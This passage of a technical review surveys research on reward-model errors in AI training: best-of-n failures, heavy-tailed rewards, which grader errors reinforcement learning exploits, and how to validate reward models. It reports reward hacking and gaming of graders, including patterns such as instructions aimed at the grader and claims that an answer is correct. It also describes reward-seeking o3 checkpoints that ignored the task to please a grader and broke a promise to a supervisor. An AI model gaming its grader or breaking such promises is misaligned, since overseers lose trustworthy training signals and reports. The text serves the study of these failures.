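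Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the trouble begins. If the scores of correct and wrong answers have means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, with $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

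$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

For the last column of the table, this is about 7 samples, but it would be about 270,000 if the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.2 instead of 1.5. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether the problem occurs in practice.

Yano and colleagues applied six leading reward models to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and policy. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This suggests that many current reward models would fail with enough samples. The evidence is indirect because a few wrong answers with very low scores also raise the variance but do no harm.

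### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to protect against a judge's errors when rewards have a heavy tail.

Suppose the chance that an output scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Moving 0.1% of a policy's probability to outputs scoring above 10,000 would raise the average score by about 20 points at a KL divergence of only 0.01. Moving a smaller share to still higher scores would give the same gain with less divergence. If the chance of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same 0.1% shift would require a divergence of about 10. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

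Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

Two open reward models were tested for heavy tails. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, were close to normally distributed over 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat. A search for extreme inputs found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from Llama and an average reward only about 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it does not rule out worse cases.

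The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments still led to overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depended on quality, whereas their guarantee for light-tailed errors assumes that they don't. A normal-looking distribution of scores is therefore not enough to show that a judge is safe to optimise against.

A reward with an upper bound prevents runaway scores, but squeezing the scores into a fixed range without changing their order does not change which output best-of-n selects. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily. For a class of reward tails that includes some heavy ones, this limits how far the score can rise at a given divergence, but it does not guarantee that the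 higher-scoring outputs are better.

### Tests on simulated and real judges

To test a judge's top-ranked outputs directly, Gui and colleagues measure the tail excess,

$$\mathcal{T}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \big(Q(u) - \mu\big)\, du,$$

where $\mu$ is the policy's average true reward. This is the average true reward of outputs above quantile $\tau$, minus the overall average. A negative value means that the judge's favourite outputs are worse than random ones.

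A first set of 162 simulations used up to 512 samples and varied the distribution of true rewards, the kind of error, and the correlation between score and true reward. When true rewards were spread evenly over a fixed range, the results matched the theory. True reward never declined with Gaussian errors and levelled off with Laplace errors, but it declined at every correlation with the four heaviest-tailed error distributions. With the heaviest-tailed of these, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in true reward from 12 samples to 32 and made the later fall smaller, but true reward still fell. With Student-t errors that had a much lighter tail, true reward was still improving at 512 samples, although the theory predicts an eventual fall.

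Another twelve simulations used Gaussian errors whose size depended on output quality. In the six runs where good outputs had larger errors, true reward was still rising at 512 samples. In the six where bad outputs had larger errors, true reward fell in four, and in the worst it ended below that of a randomly chosen output. In one of those four runs, the judge ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet true reward fell by 0.6 standard deviations between 32 and 512 samples.

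Failures were less common with real reward models. Four reward models scored 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. None showed a statistically supported decline when given both the question and the answer. When Tulu-3 8B received only the answer, its ranking accuracy fell from 74% to 58%. Best-of-n accuracy then peaked at 4 samples and fell 6.0 points by 256 samples (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The tail excess for the top 1% fell from +5.4 points to −3.1.

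When the researchers replaced the question with a placeholder but kept the usual chat format, the excess was +4.9 points and the data did not support a decline. The missing question was therefore not the whole explanation, and the change of format was probably an important cause. Developers should validate a reward model in exactly the format they will use.

The broadest test used PPE, a public collection of answers with known correctness. It has 32 answers per prompt, drawn from four policies on five tasks. Across 65 combinations of the five tasks and 13 reward models, the tail excess for the top four answers was negative in only six, all on the Python programming benchmark MBPP+. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at 2 samples and then fell by 5.9 points. With three other reward models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, a single random answer was best, and choosing among 32 lowered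 accuracy by 7.6 to 17.1 points. The wrong programs near the top tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid code.

An ordinary validation set would also have revealed these failures, because average ranking accuracy in the six combinations was between 39% and 54%.

Gui and colleagues also split the prompts for each combination in half. If the tail excess was negative on one half, they used that half to choose a limit on the number of samples and tested the limit on the other half. The limit clearly helped in 9 of 130 such tests. Tail excess predicted these cases with an AUROC of 0.983 and ranking accuracy with 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. For the six failing combinations, limiting the samples raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average, and a soft version of best-of-n raised it by just as much.

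Tail excess requires labels, while some other methods use only the scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the score distribution's upper tail for each prompt and uses it to decide how cautiously to select. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the scores, assume that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers, and stop sampling near the estimated $n^\star$. This improved accuracy on the affected problems for one reward model that failed often. But in the tests on PPE, a simple measure of the spread of the top scores, which also uses only scores, predicted failure worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.355.

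The PPE data include only 32 answers per prompt, so they cannot reveal a defect in the top 0.1% or show what happens with 1,000 samples. The results also depended on which policy wrote the answers. On MBPP+, the tail excess of Eurus-RM-7B was +13.0 points for programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points for programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

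## Which judge errors reinforcement learning exploits

The harm from a judge's errors depends on the policy as well as the judge, especially in reinforcement learning, which directly reinforces only the outputs that the policy samples. A judge may accept hundreds of kinds of worthless answer, but the policy is rewarded only for the kinds it produces.

### Why an error must appear before it can spread

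Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $T$ be the share of outputs with some trait, such as a particular kind of degenerate answer. Let $s$ be 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the rest, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability. For a yes-or-no trait, the share then changes by

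$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) = T\,(\bar\omega_{\text{trait}} - 1),$$

where $\bar\omega_{\text{trait}}$ is the average factor among outputs with the trait. If a step makes those outputs 10% more likely, a trait found in 3% of outputs gains 0.3 percentage points. A trait found in 0.01% gains 0.001 points, and one found in none gains nothing. In practice, a language model gives every text some tiny probability, and training on one output also shifts the probability of similar ones. An error missing from the samples can therefore become more common, but only indirectly.

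A trait can spread even if the judge makes no mistakes. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt and a reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

A policy cannot learn to exploit a judge's errors if they are random. Suppose a judge accepts a random 10% of wrong answers and rejects a random 10% of correct ones. Correct answers then earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so the reward still favours correct answers, but by a smaller margin. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), random noise in up to 20% of rewards left an 8-billion-parameter model's average programming score within about one point of the noise-free result, though the confidence intervals include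 larger losses.

Systematic errors depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword, and Gupta and Joshi point out that a policy can learn to produce that property. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that such errors can delay training, make it level off too early or ruin it, and that a judge's average error rate is not enough to predict whether the judge is reliable.

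Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge mathematical answers. Fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, from 0.49 to 0.62. In reinforcement learning, the policy learned to fool the fine-tuned judge but not the original model, even though the original was less accurate.

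### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues explain such cases by counting how often each error would earn a reward. If a training step samples $N$ outputs, the policy produces pattern $f$ with propensity $p_f$, and the judge accepts it with probability $a_f$, the pattern's exposure is

$$E_f = N\, p_f\, a_f.$$

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewarded outputs that contain it in each step. At 256 outputs a step, a pattern that appears in 3% of the policy's outputs and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 4.6. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of outputs but that the judge accepts 95% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. A test of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as the worse flaw, but the policy would be rewarded for the first more than six times as often.

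Lyu and colleagues used 14 patterns of degenerate answers to test whether exposure predicts exploitation. They had looked for the same patterns in the untrained policy's outputs. The patterns include bare claims that the answer is correct, instructions aimed at the grader, and opening phrases with no reasoning after them. They submitted an example of each pattern as the answer to 471 problems and measured how often each judge accepted it.

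The untrained policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced the patterns so rarely that total exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all of them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy. This made propensity vary independently of the judges' acceptance rates.

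The 36 main GRPO runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four runs crossed four judges with hard and easy problems and the three policy versions, nine used three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls without seeded patterns. The judge supplied the only reward, while a hidden checker recorded which answers were correct. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers with that pattern rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

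In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. In five of them, that pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest acceptance rate. The table compares exposure with simpler predictors by AUROC, which measures how well each predictor separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones across the 24 runs with the first four judges.

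| Predictor | AUROC | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 of 12 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.937 | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity | 0.847 | 2 of 12 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 | Cannot rank patterns |

Acceptance rate has a high AUROC mainly because judges reject many of the patterns almost every time, which makes those patterns easy to rule out. It is much worse at predicting which accepted pattern the policy will find first. Less accurate judges were predicted to be exploited more, but the opposite was more often true.

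The experiment also included the two judges from Huang and colleagues' puzzle, a fine-tuned judge and its base model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted one of the patterns on 63% of problems and another on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the base model. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base model in one.

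Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. A curve fitted to the 12 runs puts the start at about step $281/E^{1.03}$, where $E$ is exposure. That is step 58 for an exposure of 4.6 and about step 390 for an exposure of 0.7, which is after the end of a 300-step run. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 (0.75% of outputs at 256 outputs a step) was exploited in the main runs. This cut-off should not be applied to other batch sizes, because a larger batch raises every pattern's exposure without changing its share of the training signal.

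### Why exploitation happened only on hard problems

The original policy had succeeded once or twice in eight attempts on each hard problem, and five to seven times on each easy one. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones, even though the judges accepted the patterns equally often on both.

GRPO's normalisation makes each accepted exploit worth more on a hard problem. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, every accepted answer gets the advantage

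$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An exploit's advantage is 2.5 when it is the only accepted answer in its group and 0.5 when it is one of six accepted answers. Early in training, the average advantage of an accepted answer was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

The judge also has to accept a pattern more often than the policy's other answers. If it accepts the pattern 60% of the time and all answers 21% of the time, producing the pattern raises the expected reward. If the judge accepts 64% of all answers, the same pattern is slightly worse than average and training tends to make it rarer. A score that combines propensity with this expected advantage reached an AUROC of 0.993. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

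### Blocked patterns and later takeovers

In four further runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the runs, while acceptance rate did so in none. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than the policy's average answer (30% against 26%), and the pattern did not spread. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, the policy moved to another, so exploitation was delayed by only 10 or 20 steps. Fixing a judge's errors one at a time may therefore gain little if several have high exposure.

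Six more runs used only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Exposure again predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six. Acceptance rate would have predicted the wrong pattern in four of these runs, and propensity would have done so in the other two.

Exposure at the start does not predict what happens afterwards. In three of the six runs, the second pattern began to spread 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300, although the second pattern's starting exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5. Once the first pattern fills most groups, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's own rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. Propensity therefore matters most early on, but acceptance rate matters more later if the policy still produces the pattern. In another run, the policy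 had stopped producing the pattern that the judge accepted more often, and the first pattern stayed dominant.

Artificial seeding is the main weakness of this evidence. The seeded patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than one would expect by accident, and without seeding the policy exploited no errors. The experiments show which of several available errors a policy finds first, but not how a rare error becomes common enough to matter. The 12 main runs with exploitation also started from only three policies, and all runs used the same small model and mathematics problems with integer answers.

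### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Lyu and colleagues consider only bad answers that receive a reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse any difference between the proxy reward and the gold reward, including good outputs that score too low. In their simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each output, and a higher logit makes the output more likely. Policy-gradient training changes the logit of output $y$ at the rate

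$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its proxy reward and $V$ the policy's average proxy reward. As with exposure, an output gains little if it is rare, however high its reward.

Suppose the best output has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.284. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre output first. Once it has, the best output is rare and only 0.2 points better than the average, so further progress is very slow.

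If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. The best output's logit then grows at 0.020 and the mediocre one's shrinks at 0.004, so the policy moves directly towards the best output. Shang and colleagues proved that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start. The table summarises their categories.

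| Error in the proxy reward | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | None given | Harmful, can cause reward hacking |
| A bad output scores above the policy's initial average but below the best output | The bad output starts out more likely than the best one | Harmful, can slow progress |
| An output gets a wrong score below the policy's initial average | It is not the best output | Usually benign |
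| A very unlikely output gets any wrong score | Training is short enough | Benign |
| A mediocre output scores too low | It starts out more likely than the best one | Beneficial, can speed progress |

The condition on very unlikely outputs is stricter than it sounds. The theorem keeps the policy within a distance $\epsilon$ of one trained on the gold reward if the outputs with wrong scores have a total initial probability of at most

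$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest scoring error, $B$ the largest size of an output's feature vector and $T$ the training time. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and the other quantities equal to 1, the limit is about 5 in a million. Doubling the training time lowers it to about 2 in 10 billion. The theorem therefore supports ignoring rare errors in a short run, but it guarantees very little for a long one.

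The theory's main simplifications are that each output's logit is a linear function of fixed features, training uses exact gradients instead of samples, and there is only one prompt. The proof about beneficial errors also assumes that the outputs' features are unrelated. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, moving towards it may be a useful step, and penalising it may not help.

Shang and colleagues tested one implication on a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, giving half the reward for following either one could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked. In some cases, partial credit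 succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so developers cannot assume that a stricter judge is better.

### Accurate reward models that give slow progress

A reward model can also hold back training without ranking a single pair of outputs wrongly. Policy-gradient training depends on the differences between rewards, and ranking accuracy ignores the size of those differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure them with the reward variance,

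$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

which is the variance of the scores across the policy's own outputs for a prompt. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power $-1/3$.

Suppose three equally likely outputs score 1, 0 and −1 with one reward model and 0.01, 0 and −0.01 with another. Both models rank every pair correctly, but the second model's scores have a variance 10,000 times smaller, so the minimum training time with it is about 22 times longer. GRPO removes this difference in scale by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but the division also magnifies any noise that separates nearly equal scores.

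To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against several reward models adjusted to the same overall scale. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward. One proxy ranked outputs exactly as the gold reward did but scored them much closer together, so it had perfect accuracy and a variance of only 0.111. Training against it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against a learned reward model that had a variance of 0.630 but ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's outputs correctly. For about the first two passes through the training prompts, training against one learned proxy raised the gold reward more than training against the gold reward itself, which had a variance of 0.256.

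A reward model with high variance can still be unsafe to optimise for longer. With the learned proxies, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but not in gold reward, because its accuracy was poor. The best reward model also depended on the policy. For best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

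### Errors that the starting policy does not show

Researchers can measure exposure only for patterns they have thought to look for. A policy that works out what its grader rewards could produce a different error for each task, and each might be absent from the starting policy's samples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-seeking" for behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. It gives the example of a training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

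To measure this tendency, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users or developers preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that both copies write code in the style their grader prefers. Across four checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less.

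The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a test with more serious consequences, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish a programming task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

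These results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the extra fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs. The experiments also measure responses to invented preferences, not the exploitation of a real judge's mistakes. Still, they suggest that a policy's ability to find errors in a judge can grow during training, which an audit of the starting policy would miss.

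*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests why varied training might encourage this. Suppose a step's 256 outputs are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on just one kind, where it appears in 1% of outputs and is always accepted, has an exposure of 0.026. If reasoning about the grader appears in 0.1% of all outputs and works half the time on every kind of task, its exposure is 0.128. With enough variety, reward-seeking can come to dominate in the toy model even when it is very rare at the start.

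Developers could try to include such reasoning in an exposure audit, but counting only what the model writes would probably underestimate how often it occurs. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

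## Which validation sets predict a reward model's results after optimisation

A validation set helps developers choose a reward model only if the reward models that score well on it also produce good policies. Researchers can test this by optimising a policy against each of several reward models and comparing the outcomes with the validation scores. Each reward model provides only one data point and may need its own training run, so most correlations in this literature use only 9 to 17 reward models.

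### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models with controlled faults. They trained all ten from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same public comparisons but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold. The initial policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They optimised it against each reward model, using either the best of 1,280 samples or PPO without a KL penalty, and calculated

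$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_{\text{init}})}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward, and $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ are the policies optimised against the proxy and the gold reward with the same settings. A share of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold reward. A negative share means optimising against the proxy made the policy worse.

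The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation between a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and its share of the gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict the gain, but proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different gains.

The 90 pairs reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would. A second set of PPO runs without a KL penalty gave a correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61, which is a reason to give little weight to differences of 0.1. A KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.67. Wen and colleagues think a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable and so easier to predict. However, with this penalty, the policy trained against the most accurate proxy ranked lower on average.

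If a proxy differs from the gold reward only by independent, normally distributed noise, its ranking accuracy $A$ determines how much of each extra point of proxy reward is real. Wen and colleagues solved this relation numerically, but a standard formula for normal variables gives it exactly:

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)}+\text{Var(noise)}} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

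The fraction of each extra point of accuracy that is real rises with accuracy, from 0.21 at 65% to 0.5 at 75% and 0.79 at 85%.

The best-of-n results included clear exceptions to this curve. The gold reward hardly fell under any proxy when it came from the model trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably under nearly all of them, including proxies of similar accuracy, when it came from a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Independent normal noise cannot cause a fall, so the proxies must have had other errors that their accuracy did not reveal.

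### Which responses to compare

Wen and colleagues also varied the quality of the responses in the validation pairs. They sorted several responses to each prompt by gold reward, then drew the better and the worse response of each pair from chosen parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted the outcome best when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. They attribute this to PPO moving the policy further, so that its outputs ranked near the top and errors there mattered more.

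The best-of-n result seems to conflict with the finding that large samples depend on the judge's highest-scoring outputs. A possible reason is that randomly flipped labels make a reward model worse across the whole range, and pairs with clear quality differences measure that damage well. Measuring a defect confined to a reward model's top scores would require pairs of top-scoring outputs.

Accuracy also predicted the outcome better with more responses per prompt. With two sampled responses, it correlated at 0.64 with the outcome for both optimisers. With five responses, which form ten pairs, the correlation was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO, and the best alternative rank statistic reached 0.68 and 0.69. Calibration error, which measures how well score differences match the probability of being right, barely predicted the outcome (0.17 and 0.06). For best-of-n, RewardBench's original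 pairs did better than any of these, so the choice of responses can matter more than their number.

Extra responses also take more comparisons to label, so Wen and colleagues compared designs with the same number of simulated human comparisons. The simulated annotators chose correctly 88% of the time when two responses differed by one point of gold reward. Sorting five responses to one prompt can take as few as seven comparisons and settles all ten pairs, whereas seven comparisons on separate prompts settle only seven pairs. However, the ten pairs share responses and cover one prompt instead of seven. With the number of comparisons fixed, extra responses per prompt improved the prediction for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

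### Length, style and the source of wrong answers

The reward models in that experiment shared an architecture and differed only in random noise. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used 14 public reward models with more varied faults. Nine score a whole answer, and five are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The main task was mathematics, where a correct final answer can stand in for the gold reward.

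To summarise each reward model's performance under best-of-n in one number, they defined

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $k$ is the largest value of $x$ in the experiment. $f$ is the gain in true reward when answers are selected using the gold reward, and $g$ is the gain when they are selected using the proxy. Both are fitted curves of the form $x(\alpha-\beta x)$, the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues. A perfect proxy has $\gamma = 0$, and one no better than random choice has $\gamma = 1$.

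The measure $\gamma$ includes all the gain lost to a poor proxy, whether or not the true reward ever falls, although Kim and colleagues call it the degree of overoptimisation. For example, suppose $f(x) = x(0.30-0.03x)$ and $g(x) = x(0.20-0.06x)$, with up to 1,024 samples. The gain from the proxy peaks at about 43 samples and then falls, and $\gamma$ is 0.59. A proxy that always achieved 41% of the gold curve's gain would have the same $\gamma$, even though its gain would never decline.

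Calculating $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a validation set that would predict it with less scoring. They compared 16 designs on the problems in MATH-500. The table shows half of them, for one of the two policies. $r^2$ is the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that a linear fit on the validation score explains. Kim and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ once with a strong process reward model as the gold reward and once with true correctness.

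| Correct answers | Wrong answers | $r^2$, gold model | $r^2$, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One from unaligned GPT-4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Human solution | One from a random model | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from unaligned GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | 0.14 | 0.21 |
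| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from varied models | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Three from varied models | Three from varied models, strict score | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Three from varied models | Three from varied models, average score | 0.78 | 0.89 |

RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics. The human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens (word pieces). The solutions from unaligned GPT-4, a version not trained on human feedback, are wordier and average 407. A reward model can therefore pick the human solution by its length or style without checking the mathematics.

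One reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose correctly in 95% of the original pairs. Its score fell to 20% when GPT-4o had rewritten the human solutions step by step. It was also the worst of the 14 models at choosing among 64 answers from the same policy, picking a correct answer for 26% of the problems. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored only 66% on the original pairs but picked a correct answer for 53% of the problems, the second-best result. A developer who compared these two models on the original pairs would therefore have chosen the one that was worse at picking correct answers from the policy.

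Rewriting the human solutions was not enough while the wrong answers still came from unaligned GPT-4. When the wrong answers all came from a single other model, the results depended heavily on which model was used, and restyling one answer added little variety. The best designs drew several wrong answers from a varied pool, so a reward model could not do well by recognising patterns typical of one model.

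The validation sets and the calculation of $\gamma$ used the same 500 problems, which favoured good predictions. Kim and colleagues also tested their design on programming and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. It predicted programming results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. For safety, it had a Spearman correlation above 0.6 with the outcome, although the $r^2$ was not significant. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with the safety outcome.

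### Fitting the validation set to one outcome

The last two rows of the table use the same answers but different scoring rules. The strict score counts a problem as correct only if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The average score is the share of the nine pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. A reward model that misranks one pair in each of ten problems scores 0% by the strict rule and 89% by the average rule.

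The strict score predicted $\gamma$ better, but it was relatively weak at predicting results after PPO. Across the 16 designs, those that predicted $\gamma$ better generally also predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point, after which their PPO predictions got worse. The design that best predicted PPO results had an $r^2$ above 0.83, while one that predicted $\gamma$ with an $r^2$ close to 0.9 had an $r^2$ of only 0.74 for PPO results. Kim and colleagues see this as Goodhart's law applying to the benchmark itself and advise using $\gamma$ as a check instead of a target.

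The explanation is plausible, since $\gamma$ comes from best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of responses, while PPO also depends on the size of score differences. But the evidence for the decline is weak. The PPO results cover at most ten reward models, and with ten, an $r^2$ of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.93. Accuracy also varied little under PPO. With the policy in the table, it ranged from 26% to 30%, compared with 26% to 56% under best-of-n, and each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

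Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, linked their benchmark to results after training. They used reward models to train policies through the full process of reinforcement learning from human feedback, then had people compare the policies on a large crowdsourcing platform. They examined how 12 metrics in 12 domains correlated with those human preferences. The resulting benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has proxy tasks that include human preferences and answers whose correctness can be verified. Gui and colleagues used PPE in their tests of best-of-n.

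Human judgement is a better standard than a gold reward model, but choosing among many metrics brings back the selection problem. Twelve metrics in each of 12 domains could give 144 candidate predictors. If only ten reward models had been used to train policies, the best of 144 independent predictors with no real predictive value would still typically show a correlation of about 0.75 with the results after optimisation. A metric chosen this way needs to be tested on reward models that were not used to choose it, and preferably in a new training setup as well.

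### High-scoring reward models that train poor policies

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested whether benchmark scores remain reliable across training setups. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which lowers the risk that a reward model has already seen them. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%, instead of the 50% expected with two responses. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

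RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n performance well. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven other benchmarks when each reward model chose among 16 responses. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger policies got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for a policy that already does well.

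They also ran PPO from the same policy against 17 reward models. The table gives benchmark averages, which cover different tasks for best-of-n and PPO. The initial policy scored 54.1 on the PPO tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, training data includes Tulu comparisons | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
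| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on other comparisons | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

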